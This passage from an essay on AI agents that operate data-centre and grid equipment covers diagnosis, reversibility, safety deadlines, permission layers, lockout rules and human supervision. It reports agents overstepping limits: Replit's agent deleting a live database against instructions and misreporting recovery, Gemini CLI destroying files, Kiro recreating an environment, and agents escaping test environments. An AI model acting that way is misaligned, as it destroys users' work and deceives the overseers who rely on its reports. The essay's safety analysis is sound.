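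Newer models would not fix the bigger problem, which is that the benchmarks barely test whether an agent can tell a physical fault from a software fault. In AIOpsLab, ITBench and OpenRCA, nearly every fault is in software or its configuration, or is a simulated failure inside a test system, so an agent that never suspects hardware would score almost as well as one that does. AssetOpsBench does cover physical equipment, but its questions are mostly about retrieving and interpreting records, and the agent doesn't have to choose between restarting a system and sending someone to the site.

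A better test would present the same symptom with different causes. For example, it could include 100 unresponsive servers, 50 that have hung and 50 with dead power supplies. An agent that always blames software would score 50%. If 95 of the servers had hung, the same agent would score 95% without being any better at diagnosis. The test should also let the agent request further checks, such as a power meter reading, with a score penalty for each, because deciding when to gather more information is a large part of diagnosis. Choosing an acceptable action is a separate matter, since a correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful command.

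### Reboot or visit?

An agent that can't identify the fault may still have enough information to choose what to do. Suppose a reboot takes 0.25 hours and a technician's visit takes 6 hours. The visit fixes either kind of fault. The reboot fixes a software fault and does nothing for a physical one. If p is the probability that the fault is in software, the expected downtime is:

- visit immediately: 6 hours
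- reboot first, and send someone if it fails: 0.25 + (1 − p) × 6 hours

Rebooting first is better if 0.25 is less than 6p, or p is greater than 0.25/6, about 4%. Even an agent that is 90% sure of a physical fault should therefore try a reboot first, which explains why operators often make rebooting the first step in their repair ladders.

The answer changes if rebooting can make a physical fault worse. A server with a failing disk may run for days but never start again, and its replacement then has to rebuild the data. Let D be the further hours lost when someone reboots physically faulty equipment. Rebooting first now takes 0.25 + (1 − p) × (6 + D) hours on average, so p must exceed

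(0.25 + D) / (6 + D)

| Further hours lost, D | Reboot first only if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 100 | 95% |

If D is 20, an agent that is 70% sure the fault is in the software should send a technician, even though a reboot would probably work.

The same numbers show how much time a better diagnosis would save. If p is 50%, an agent that always identified the fault correctly would reboot half the time and send a technician half the time, for an average of 3.125 hours. If a mistaken reboot is harmless, trying it first takes 3.25 hours on average, so perfect diagnosis saves only seven and a half minutes. If D is 20, an agent without a diagnosis should send a technician every time, which takes 6 hours, and perfect diagnosis saves almost three hours. An operator should therefore spend money on meters and models mainly for equipment that a mistaken reboot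 can harm, since the agent can diagnose faults in other equipment by trying a reboot.

A reboot doesn't always clear a software fault, so one failed reboot doesn't rule software out. If a reboot clears 90% of software faults and the probability of a software fault starts at 50%, a failed reboot lowers that probability to about 9%. A second attempt then has about an 8% chance of success, which is still worth a quarter of an hour if the reboot is harmless. A third attempt, with a chance under 1%, would not be. In practice, the second attempt is less likely to work than this calculation suggests, because a fault that persists after one reboot is likely to persist after another.

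All of this depends on p, which an operator can estimate from records. If 150 of the last 200 silent servers came back after a reboot and stayed healthy, p is about 75%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough when the threshold is 4%. A threshold of 78% falls within the margin of error, so the agent should get another measurement or send the technician. A language model's stated confidence of 90% can replace these records only if someone has checked how often the model is right at that level of confidence.

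D is often harder to estimate than p because it includes harm to everything connected to the equipment. The work in El Dorado went ahead on a busy Friday afternoon because Duffy's department thought the site was remote and had little or no effect on national air traffic (KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*). If that had been true, forcing the installation would have risked little.

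## Why can a wrong action on equipment not simply be undone?

An agent that sends a wrong command can often restore the old setting within seconds, but the physical effects of the mistake may remain. If the command cut power to a bakery, for instance, the bread that was in the ovens is still ruined after the power returns.

In the server hall example, now with invented figures, the servers give off 1 megawatt (MW) of heat, which is 1 megajoule (MJ) every second. Warming the hall and everything in it by 1 °C takes 10 MJ, which engineers call the effective heat capacity. An agent closes the main chilled-water valve by mistake and reopens it 100 seconds later. By then the hall has absorbed 100 MJ and is 10 °C warmer.

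The cooling plant now has to remove this stored heat as well as the heat the servers are still producing. If it can remove 1.2 MW, it has 0.2 MW to spare for the stored heat, so the hall needs another 500 seconds to return to its old temperature. If the plant can remove only 1 MW, the hall stays too warm until someone reduces the load. Timed reversion would reopen the valve on schedule but would not remove the stored heat.

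### Four classes of action

Operators can sort actions by what it would take to undo them:

| Class | Example | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Raising the air temperature set point by half a degree for a minute | Sending the old set point |
| Reversible within a time limit | Stopping the only chilled-water pump | Restarting the pump before the servers overheat |
| Reversible at a cost | Cutting the power to racks in the middle of a calculation | Restarting the servers and repeating all the work since the last save |
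| Irreversible | Opening a valve that releases untreated sewage into a river | Nothing can; closing the valve only stops the release |

How easily a command can be undone depends on the state of the plant as well as on the command. Stopping a pump is easily reversible while a standby pump is ready to take over. If the standby is disassembled for maintenance, there is only limited time to undo the same command. A fixed list of "safe" commands will therefore be wrong some of the time.

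The equipment may also block the command that would undo the mistake. A chiller's compressor often has to stay off for several minutes before restarting, because frequent starts damage the motor. If the hall overheats before then, an agent that stops the only chiller can't correct its mistake in time, however quickly it notices.

Some commands destroy equipment. In the 2007 Aurora Generator Test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands. They were studying cyberattacks and did not use an AI agent, so the test provides no estimate of how often an agent would destroy equipment by accident.

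Preparation can move an action from one class to another. Deleting a database is irreversible if there is no other copy, but a recent backup makes the data recoverable with some effort. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends preparations for software agents such as read-only backups, old versions that nothing can overwrite, and a journal that records each operation before the agent carries it out. Equipment has no backup copy, so the nearest equivalents are spare parts and buffers. A tank of cold water that can cool the hall for ten minutes gives the agent ten more minutes to correct a mistake.

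An agent's opinion about what it can undo is weak evidence. Vanlightly describes a 2025 case involving software rather than equipment, in which an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back.

In the second case, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in that folder. An agent that reverses its commands in order has the same problem when a valve jams, so it needs to measure the state of the equipment before it tries to undo anything.

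### A deadline of 150 seconds

Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous fault and the harm, if nobody does anything. A response prevents the harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < process safety time

All these times count from the start of the fault, not from the alarm. Action time includes the delay before the equipment responds, such as the time a pump takes to get water moving again.

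Suppose the pump in the invented hall stops and the servers keep running. The temperature rises at

1 MW ÷ 10 MJ per kelvin = 0.1 kelvin per second

where a kelvin (K) is the same size as a degree Celsius. If the hall starts at 25 °C and the servers suffer damage above 40 °C, the margin is 15 K. The process safety time is 15 ÷ 0.1, or 150 seconds.

An agent and a person might respond as follows:

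| Step | Agent | Person called from home |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a rise of 3 K | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Decide what to do | 45 seconds | 5 minutes, including answering the phone |
| Travel to the site | None | 30 minutes |
| Start the standby pump and get water flowing | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Total | 135 seconds | 36.5 minutes |

The agent succeeds with 15 seconds to spare, while the person is more than half an hour late. Even with a laptop and no drive, the person would need six and a half minutes, which is still too long. This strongly supports letting software act alone on this fault.

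The agent could easily lose this margin, though. The process safety time falls to 125 seconds if the servers work 20% harder, or to 130 seconds if the hall starts 2 °C warmer. The agent takes 135 seconds, so it would be late in either case. Asking a person for approval would also use up the margin unless the answer came within 15 seconds. The 135 seconds also has to be close to the agent's worst case. If it is only the average, the agent will miss the deadline in many of its slower runs.

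A simple automatic rule can extend the deadline. Suppose it shuts down half the servers as soon as the hall has warmed by 3 K, at 30 seconds. The remaining 12 K of margin then lasts 12 ÷ 0.05, or 240 seconds, so the deadline moves from 150 seconds to 270. If the rule shuts down 80% of the servers, the deadline moves to 630 seconds, and even the person with the laptop has time to start the pump. Shutting down servers loses work, but it is reversible and leaves more time to prevent irreversible damage. The agent then has to decide only how to restore cooling, and it has longer to do so.

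Real halls heat up at very different rates, so an agent that is too slow for one hall may have plenty of time in another. Google's hall in the Netherlands took about two hours to overheat in July 2026. An operator should measure the temperature rise in a controlled test at a realistic load.

### An outage that outlasted its cause

A cloud outage in October 2025 shows how much damage can remain after software has the right setting again. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the outage to interference between two automated processes and mentions no AI agent.

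DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services rely. One program, the planner, regularly writes a new list of the network addresses at which computers can reach DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the enactor, enter these lists in DNS, the internet's address book. On the night of 19 October, this happened in the Northern Virginia region:

1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
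2. The planner meanwhile produced many newer lists, and a second enactor entered one of them.
3. The second enactor began to delete very old lists, as it was meant to.
4. The first enactor finally entered its list for DynamoDB's main address, overwriting the newer one. Its check from step 1 was out of date.
5. The second enactor deleted that list because it was so old, which left the main address with no entries at all.

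The deletion also prevented every enactor from making further updates, so people had to repair the system by hand. Retrying a delayed update and deleting old lists are both sensible, and each program worked as intended. An agent that reads the state of a plant, takes 45 seconds to choose an action and then acts has the same weakness as the first enactor. It should read the state again just before sending the command.

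Engineers restored the DNS entries at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. But customers could not reliably start new virtual servers until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours later.

The delay came from changes that had built up during the failure. AWS's management software keeps a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since before midnight. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before the software could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the management machines, and by 5:28 the leases were back.

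New servers could then start, but another backlog delayed their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of them before the settings arrived, found them unreachable and removed healthy equipment from service. Engineers turned off part of that automation at 9:36. In Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, automation had tried to replace machines whose logins had expired. No replacements could start, so some customers' databases stayed unavailable until 4:05 the next morning, almost 26 hours after the DNS repair.

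An agent that repaired the DNS entries in ten minutes would probably have saved far more than two and a half hours, because fewer leases would have expired. Once leases had expired, repairing the DNS entries was only the first step in the recovery. Amazon Web Services turned off the DNS planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

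### "Delete and recreate"

An AI agent was involved in a smaller AWS disruption two months later, although Amazon denies that the AI caused it. The Financial Times report *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours.

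Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

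The Financial Times reported at least two outages involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder reports that Amazon had told the newspaper the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The dispute therefore seems to be about what the second incident affected, not whether it happened.

Even if Amazon's explanation of the December disruption is correct, Kiro may still be partly at fault. Access controls determine which actions are possible, and the agent chooses among them. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer might not have chosen to. In its public reply, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro did. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems, which should help whichever explanation is right.

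A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the full incident records.

Deleting and recreating is often a reasonable repair for software. Autopilot did much the same when it reinstalled a server's operating system. This works because the operator has a stored copy of the software and can rebuild the environment, although the operator apparently lost 13 hours in this case. A pump or transformer has no stored copy, so an agent that learned this method on software should not use it at a plant.

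### When everyone switches at once

An action that is harmless when one operator takes it can do harm when many take it together. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 3,800 MW from the grid. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, calls it the largest such event it has experienced. The event involved conventional protection systems, and PJM mentions no AI agent.

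The timeline comes from Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and from preliminary findings by Dominion Energy, the local utility:

- **07:56:09:** A wire on a high-voltage line had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let it overheat. Circuit breakers cut off the line within about a twentieth of a second. They then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, and cut it off again each time.
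- **07:56:33:** Data centres had moved 2,970 MW of load to their backup power supplies. With so much less demand, the voltage on the grid rose.
- **07:57:40:** The high voltage caused data centres to move another 1,099 MW.
- **07:59:** Dominion connected two reactors, devices that lower the voltage.
- **08:06:** The imbalance between supply and demand was back within its permitted range.

The two waves add up to slightly more than PJM's total, which may change as the review continues. Customers returned their load to the grid within 30 minutes.

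Every step made sense locally. The breakers isolated a broken line, and the data centres protected their computers from abnormal voltage. A single data centre can also easily reverse a switch to backup power. But together, the first data centres to switch created the high voltage that set off the second wave 67 seconds later, so an operator had about a minute to prevent it.

PJM reported no significant harm to the grid's reliability, so this was closer to a near miss than a disaster. The trend is more worrying, because similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 MW each. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive and should have stayed connected through a fault that the breakers had cleared normally. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which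 writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the 2024 event. NERC found that the customers' own protection equipment, not the utility's, had disconnected all of the load.

Agents that share a model or a rule could produce the same effect. Suppose 100 data centres use 40 MW each, and each has a 5% chance of disconnecting from the grid in any disturbance (the figures are invented). If they decide independently, an average of 200 MW disconnects, and more than 400 MW disconnects in only about 1% of disturbances. If they all follow the same rule and react to the same signal, the average is still 200 MW, but all 4,000 MW disconnects in 5% of disturbances and nothing disconnects in the rest. Testing one agent alone would show a 5% rate in both cases, so it would not warn the operator of the difference.

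Undoing the action also takes coordination. If all the data centres had returned at once, the grid would have gone from a large surplus of power to a large shortage.

### The RAND simulations

RAND, a US research organisation, has simulated a related but slightly different problem. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing mathematical model of an electricity grid. Some players pay to generate power, and others, called aggregators, earn money by supplying it to consumers. All of them lose points if generation and demand don't match, and the grid's overall score combines the players' benefits, costs and penalties.

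The model selects one player at a time to change its output or load. The player chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′))

where u(a) is the player's payoff from that action, the sum runs over every action a′ it can consider, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. Good actions are therefore much more common than bad ones, but a bad one is always possible.

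Tapia and colleagues tested four possible benefits of AI: a wider choice of actions, faster decisions, more reliable communications and more consistent choice of the best action. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting. Only the wider choice of actions lowered the grid's performance as more players adopted it. It let players consider every action instead of only those close to what they were already doing.

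With few AI players, the overall score rose and stayed high, but as their number grew, more simulations fell to a much lower score and rarely recovered. Tapia and colleagues attribute these falls to rare bad choices. The next players could correct the small mistakes of a player with a small range, but a player with the full range could make a mistake too large for others to offset.

The risk of disaster can grow with the number of AI players. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI player has a 0.1% chance of making a disastrous choice on each move, and other players never make one. Over 1,000 moves, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% if a tenth of the players use AI, 39% if half do, and 63% if all do. An early trial with a few agents could easily go well and still be a poor guide to how a grid with many agents would perform.

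This differs from the July 2026 event, in which each data centre's action was sensible by itself. It also differs from RAND's plain-language summary, in which players without AI struggle to understand the AI players' unexpected moves. In the paper, the players without AI steadied the system because they could not move far. The summary's phrase "a working power grid" also overstates how realistic the paper's game-theory model is.

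The result is suggestive at best. The paper is a RAND working paper that did not go through formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the model they started from. Their version had an additional high-scoring state, and the decline they report consists of simulations leaving that state. The simulated AI players did not use any actual AI. They followed the original model's rule, and differed from the other players only because Tapia and colleagues restricted the others. Real agents might make fewer large mistakes, or they might make the same one at the same time, which the simulations do not cover.

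Other RAND work found benefits from using AI on the grid. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%.

Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the range of actions available to AI, keeping people involved, or using AI in less critical positions. However, limits can also keep the grid from performing well. When the AI players could also make only small changes, the grid settled at a score of about −970,000, far better than the −4.5 million of the failed simulations but well below the roughly −15,000 it reached with only a few unrestricted AI players. Tapia and colleagues think a wider but still limited range of actions might recover some of the difference.

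## What may an agent do without asking, and when must it hand over?

The RAND simulations limited how far a player could change its output in one move. Operators can limit a real agent's authority in several other ways. For an agent that looks after the cooling and the network in one server hall, the limits might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Limit on | Example | Mistake it limits |
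|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Only the air handlers and switches in hall 2 | A fault in hall 2 leads the agent to change something in hall 1 |
| Actions | May restart a switch but not erase its configuration | The agent destroys something it can't restore |
| Number at once | One air handler out of ten | Several units stop together |
| Frequency | Three switch restarts an hour | The agent repeats a bad remedy across the hall |
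| Conditions | Only while the hall is below 27 °C | The agent does something today that would have been harmless yesterday |

A request must satisfy all of the limits. Agents need a limit on how often they act as well as on how many devices they act on at once. An agent that mistakenly restarts switches one at a time, taking a minute for each, could still restart 60 in an hour. With a limit of three an hour, it would take 20 hours to restart them all, and someone would probably notice before then.

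### Why instructions are not enough

These limits are dependable only if the agent has no login or network route that would let it break them. A language model will usually follow limits written into its instructions, but nothing forces it to. Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to change nothing, and in 2026 AI agents at more than one company got out of their test environments. A separate program should hold the logins, check each request and send the command itself.

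Google built such a program, using conventional automation rather than an AI agent, for the networks inside its data centres. *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 58% of outages in these networks since 2018 resulted from management operations, such as upgrades and repairs. Engineers already knew how to make this work safer, but dozens of teams had to remember to take the precautions every time.

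Under CAPA, the programs that plan upgrades and repairs must send their requests to a thin layer of software, which alone can access the switches' management interfaces. This layer blocks changes to a device until traffic has moved off it, and blocks that move if the rest of the network lacks room for the traffic. It also limits how many networks can be changed at once, monitors the networks' health, and reverses some operations if their health deteriorates.

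Over five years, the total duration of outages related to management operations, adjusted for the size of Google's network, fell by 82%. Liu and colleagues give CAPA most of the credit because it was Google's main investment in reliability. They had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. Still, the design suits AI agents well because the layer applies the same checks to every request, whether or not the sender is trusted.

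### Four agents in Microsoft's network

The system that Malik describes for Microsoft's Azure network divides each incident among four AI agents:

1. The **intake agent** classifies the incident, judges its urgency, adds information about the surrounding network and decides whether the system can handle this type of incident.
2. The **planning agent** identifies the likely cause, chooses a remedy and writes a plan, including how to recognise success and when to stop.
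3. The **execution agent** locks the devices, records their condition and carries out the plan step by step.
4. The **verification agent** checks the result, watches for a relapse and triggers a rollback if the remedy has failed.

If one of them doesn't respond in time, the incident goes to a person. The remedies come from playbooks. The system builds these by recording how engineers resolve incidents, then tests them against past cases.

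Each thing the agents can do, such as reading a log or restarting a device, is a separate "skill" with its own permissions. A skill can reach only the equipment that an authorisation engine allows it to. The engine sorts actions into four risk classes: read-only, low-risk modification, high-risk modification and destructive. It also restricts agents to particular data centres or types of device, and limits how often they act and how many devices they affect at once. Malik doesn't say which actions belong in which class.

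Before attempting any fix, the system estimates the fix's blast radius, meaning the equipment and users it could affect if it goes wrong. The system checks which services and customers depend on the device, whether enough spare equipment exists to cover for it, and whether other work in progress could make things worse. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the fix and calls a person.

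These are fixed checks, because a language model's output varies from run to run. For critical decisions, the system also requires several runs to agree. Requiring agreement works well against random errors. If each run is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, three runs are all wrong only about 0.01% of the time. But if the 5% comes from a consistent error in the model's output about a type of router, all three runs will make the same mistake and the rate stays at 5%.

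The system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it automatically if the checks afterwards fail. One of Malik's principles is that every action must be reversible. No network can fully meet that standard, because restoring a configuration doesn't bring back the connections that a restart has dropped. The principle is also hard to reconcile with a risk class called "destructive", unless the class exists so the system can refuse everything in it.

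### A restart at two in the morning

Malik gives no worked example, so this one is invented. Routers A and B connect 400 servers to the rest of a network. Each can carry 100 gigabits per second, and at night the servers need 60. At 01:30 a technician takes B out of service to replace a power supply. At 02:00 A's memory is almost full, and the execution agent asks to restart A, which takes five minutes.

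| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent has the restart skill | Pass |
| Risk class | High-risk, but approved for this type of incident | Pass |
| Scope | A is in the agent's data centre | Pass |
| Frequency | One restart in the past hour; the limit is three | Pass |
| Number at once | The agent is changing no other device | Pass |
| Dependent services | 400 servers use A | Pass; the threshold is 500 |
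| Spare capacity | 0 gigabits per second would remain, and the servers need 60 | Block |
| Other work | A technician is working on B | Block |

On most nights, 100 gigabits per second would remain and the restart would go ahead. The agent, the command and router A are the same tonight, so checks on those alone would have let the agent disconnect all 400 servers.

The last two checks need both the maintenance calendar and a measurement of the live network. If the technician has logged the job but not yet switched B off, the measurement will show plenty of capacity, and only the calendar will reveal the problem. If B has failed and nobody knows, only the measurement will show it. CAPA's rule of moving traffic first provides another safeguard, because the traffic has nowhere to go if B is missing for any reason.

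The checks can also go out of date, because the technician might switch B off half a minute after the agent has checked it. A lock on router A alone wouldn't prevent this, so the system should lock the pair and let only one router out of service at a time.

Work on nearby equipment is common. The average Google data-centre network has a hardware repair every 35 minutes, by Liu and colleagues' figures. Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016), in *Evolve or Die*, examined more than 100 serious failures in Google's networks and found that many happened during a management operation.

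### Promotion and demotion

Malik's system gives agents more authority as they prove reliable:

| Level | Name | Who acts and who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The agent suggests and a person acts |
| 1 | Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves |
| 2 | Monitored | The agent acts alone and a person reviews it afterwards |
| 3 | Autonomous | The agent acts without human involvement, for approved types of incident |
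| 4 | Self-improving | The agent can also refine its own procedures |

Other schemes number their levels differently. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), the fourth and highest level is for high-impact actions, which need approval or a second person. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), Level 4 is a "governed autonomous" system. A supplier's claim to have a "Level 4 agent" therefore means little by itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* has a more useful scale, which lists for each level the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must supply, the approvals it needs and the records it must keep, all of which an operator can check.

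Malik's Level 4 needs particular care because if an agent rewrites a playbook, its success with the old version is weaker evidence about the new one. If it could also rewrite its limits or the tests used to judge it, its record would mean very little. Malik doesn't say whether any agents run at this level.

To be promoted, an agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: the share of incidents it resolves correctly, the average time it takes, the share of its actions that are unnecessary or incorrect, how often its changes are rolled back, and how often people override it. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds or the length of the period, and deciding how many successes should be enough is a statistical question.

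If an agent fails too often on one type of incident within a set time, a software rule called a circuit breaker automatically lowers its level for that type only. For example, an agent that has been clearing port errors at Level 3 and fails on four of its last 20 attempts might drop to Level 1 for port errors but continue to restart routers on its own. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice.

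This is prudent, but failures across all types are most likely to rise during a large and unusual outage, so the system could return hundreds of incidents to the engineers when they are already at their busiest. An operator has to plan to have enough people to handle them.

### Over 90% of what?

Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of well-understood failures without human intervention, and takes unnecessary action in under 5% of cases. He also reports that none of the unnecessary actions visibly affected customers, and that no autonomous action went beyond its predicted blast radius.

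These are Microsoft's figures about its own system. The 90% covers only supported types of incident, which Malik acknowledges are a subset. If they made up half of all incidents, the system would resolve about 45% of the total. The text gives no incident counts, so 5% could mean five unnecessary actions or 5,000, and a record without visible harm is much stronger evidence of safety over 50,000 actions than over 50. Malik defines the 5% as acting when no action was needed, which would exclude cases where the system applied the wrong remedy to a real fault.

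The agents resolved incidents about 100 times faster than engineers, in minutes rather than hours. Some of that difference may come from selection, because the agents handle familiar incidents and the engineers' incidents may include harder ones. The report is good evidence that such a system can run in production on routine network faults, but weak evidence about how often it makes mistakes.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a trial of similar agents at the Australian telecoms company Telstra. The agents respond to an outage by moving critical network applications to healthy hardware, which works around the fault without repairing it.

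### What to put in a work order

The agents in Malik's system call a person when they have low confidence in their plan, when an incident looks unlike past ones or when a check blocks the remedy. In the router example, if A will run out of memory in three hours and the technician will finish in one, the agent might wait until B is back and then restart A. If A has only 20 minutes, the agent should call the engineer on duty, because it can't tell whether B's old power supply has already been removed. The engineer can ask the technician whether B can return to service early.

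The person who takes over needs time to understand the situation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, notes that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A good work order can save some of that time. For the air handler with the worn bearing, it might contain the following:

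| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | Hall 2, north wall, air handler 4 |
| Measurements | Motor current up 30% since Monday; vibration has doubled |
| Suspected fault | Worn bearing, about 80% likely; a misaligned belt could look the same |
| Actions so far | Slowed the fan at 14:10 and stopped it at 14:35; no attempt to restart |
| Current state | Fan stopped, neighbouring fans at 90% speed |
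| Deadline | Before Saturday, when hot weather will use up the remaining cooling |
| Hazards | 400-volt supply; the fan may coast after it loses power; isolate at switch D4 |
| Parts | Bearing and belt, both in the store room |
| Test of the repair | One hour at full speed with normal current and vibration |

The handover should list the measurements separately from the suspected fault, so that the technician can disagree with the diagnosis without collecting the data again. It should also list the agent's actions, because they may have changed what the technician is about to examine.

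While it waits, the agent should keep the workaround running and protect the remaining spares. For example, if a hall needs eight of its ten air handlers and one has stopped, the agent should postpone any routine test that would stop another. If a second unit fails, the agent should ask for a faster repair. If a third fails, the agent should shut down some servers without waiting for anyone. The operator should set these triggers in advance.

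Liu and colleagues recommend spare network capacity for much the same reason. It lets a paused job wait for a technician without congesting the rest of the network.

The agent should also stop trying to start the broken fan, because by then the technician may have a hand in it.

### The technician keeps the key

A fan that a technician has switched off can look exactly like a failed fan to an agent. Starting it would be a sensible remedy for a failure, but could maim a technician who is working on it.

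Industry had this problem long before AI, because a colleague at a control panel can make the same mistake. The standard answer is lockout. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from the US workplace safety regulator, sets out the steps. For the fan, they go like this:

1. The technician finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses or stores, how much, and how to control them.
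2. Someone shuts the fan down in the normal way. The agent could do this step.
3. The technician opens a disconnect switch, which physically cuts the motor's power supply.
4. The technician puts a personal lock on the switch and keeps the key.
5. The technician deals with stored energy, for example by waiting for the fan to stop and blocking its blades.
6. The technician checks that the machine really is dead before starting work.

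OSHA doesn't count push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices as energy-isolating devices. A software command to stay off, or a "maintenance mode" in the building's control system, wouldn't count either, because it doesn't physically interrupt the power. When a motor's disconnect switch is locked open, a bug or a bad decision by the agent can't start the motor.

A maintenance flag in software is still useful because an agent that checks it can avoid diagnosing the silent fan as faulty, sending a second technician or counting the unit as a spare. The flag resembles a tag, the written warning that workers hang on a switch. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that a tag provides no physical restraint and may give a false sense of security.

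Before restoring power, the technician checks that the machine is intact and everyone is clear of it. Normally, only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. If that worker has gone home, the employer may have someone else remove the lock, but only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the worker is not on site, make all reasonable efforts to reach them, and make sure they know about the removal before they resume work there. When a crew works on a machine, each member adds a personal lock, so the machine stays off until the last person has finished.

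An agent should therefore never take a closed work order as permission to start a machine. The technician may have closed it early, or a colleague may still be inside. The agent should also have no way to override a lock, even in an emergency. If the hall overheats while someone is working on air handler 4, the agent has to shut down servers instead of starting the air handler.

Power lines need more coordination, because a line can receive power from more than one end. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* describes the procedure under the separate US standard for utilities. The crew asks the system operator, who controls the lines from a central office, to cut the power. The operator finds every source that could feed the line, opens the switch at each one in the right order, makes it inoperable and tags it. The crew then tests the line and connects it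 to the ground.

The operator also has to switch off automatic reclosers, which reconnect a line after a fault in case the fault has cleared, and set remote-controlled switches to local control. OSHA notes that stray radio waves have been known to operate remote-controlled switches. An agent could also operate them to restore power along another path.

Each worker in a crew would still need to keep control over the isolating devices if an agent took over some of the system operator's work. In a letter reprinted by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, OSHA explains that having a system operator does not cancel this requirement.

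### Can a supervisor catch the mistakes?

Companies often respond to worries about an agent by promising that a person will supervise it. In 1983, Bainbridge gave several reasons to doubt such promises about conventional control systems. She based her reasoning on a review of other people's research, not on an experiment of her own.

One reason is that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, according to studies going back to 1950. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the display instead, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

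Handover is also difficult because operators can lose their skill. After years of watching a computer do the job, an experienced operator may overshoot when moving a process to a new setting and have to correct, as a beginner would. Faults also tend to call for unusual actions, so people have to take over when the work is hardest.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the cooling coil in an air handler slowly clogs. The control loop opens the water valve from 50% to 70% and then to 95%, which keeps the air at 24 °C. A supervisor who watches only the temperature learns about the clog when the valve can open no further. An agent that keeps adding workarounds can hide faults this way too, so its supervisor needs to see how much spare capacity is left.

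Bainbridge's deepest objection is that if a company uses a computer because it decides better than people do, a person can't reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. She called identifying them "an impossible task". The objection applies less to an agent doing routine work that any engineer could check, given enough time.

Asking for approval before each action avoids some of these problems, since it gives the person something to do. But *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests, though this alone is little evidence of inattention because most of the requests were probably harmless.

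Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker, itself a learned classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

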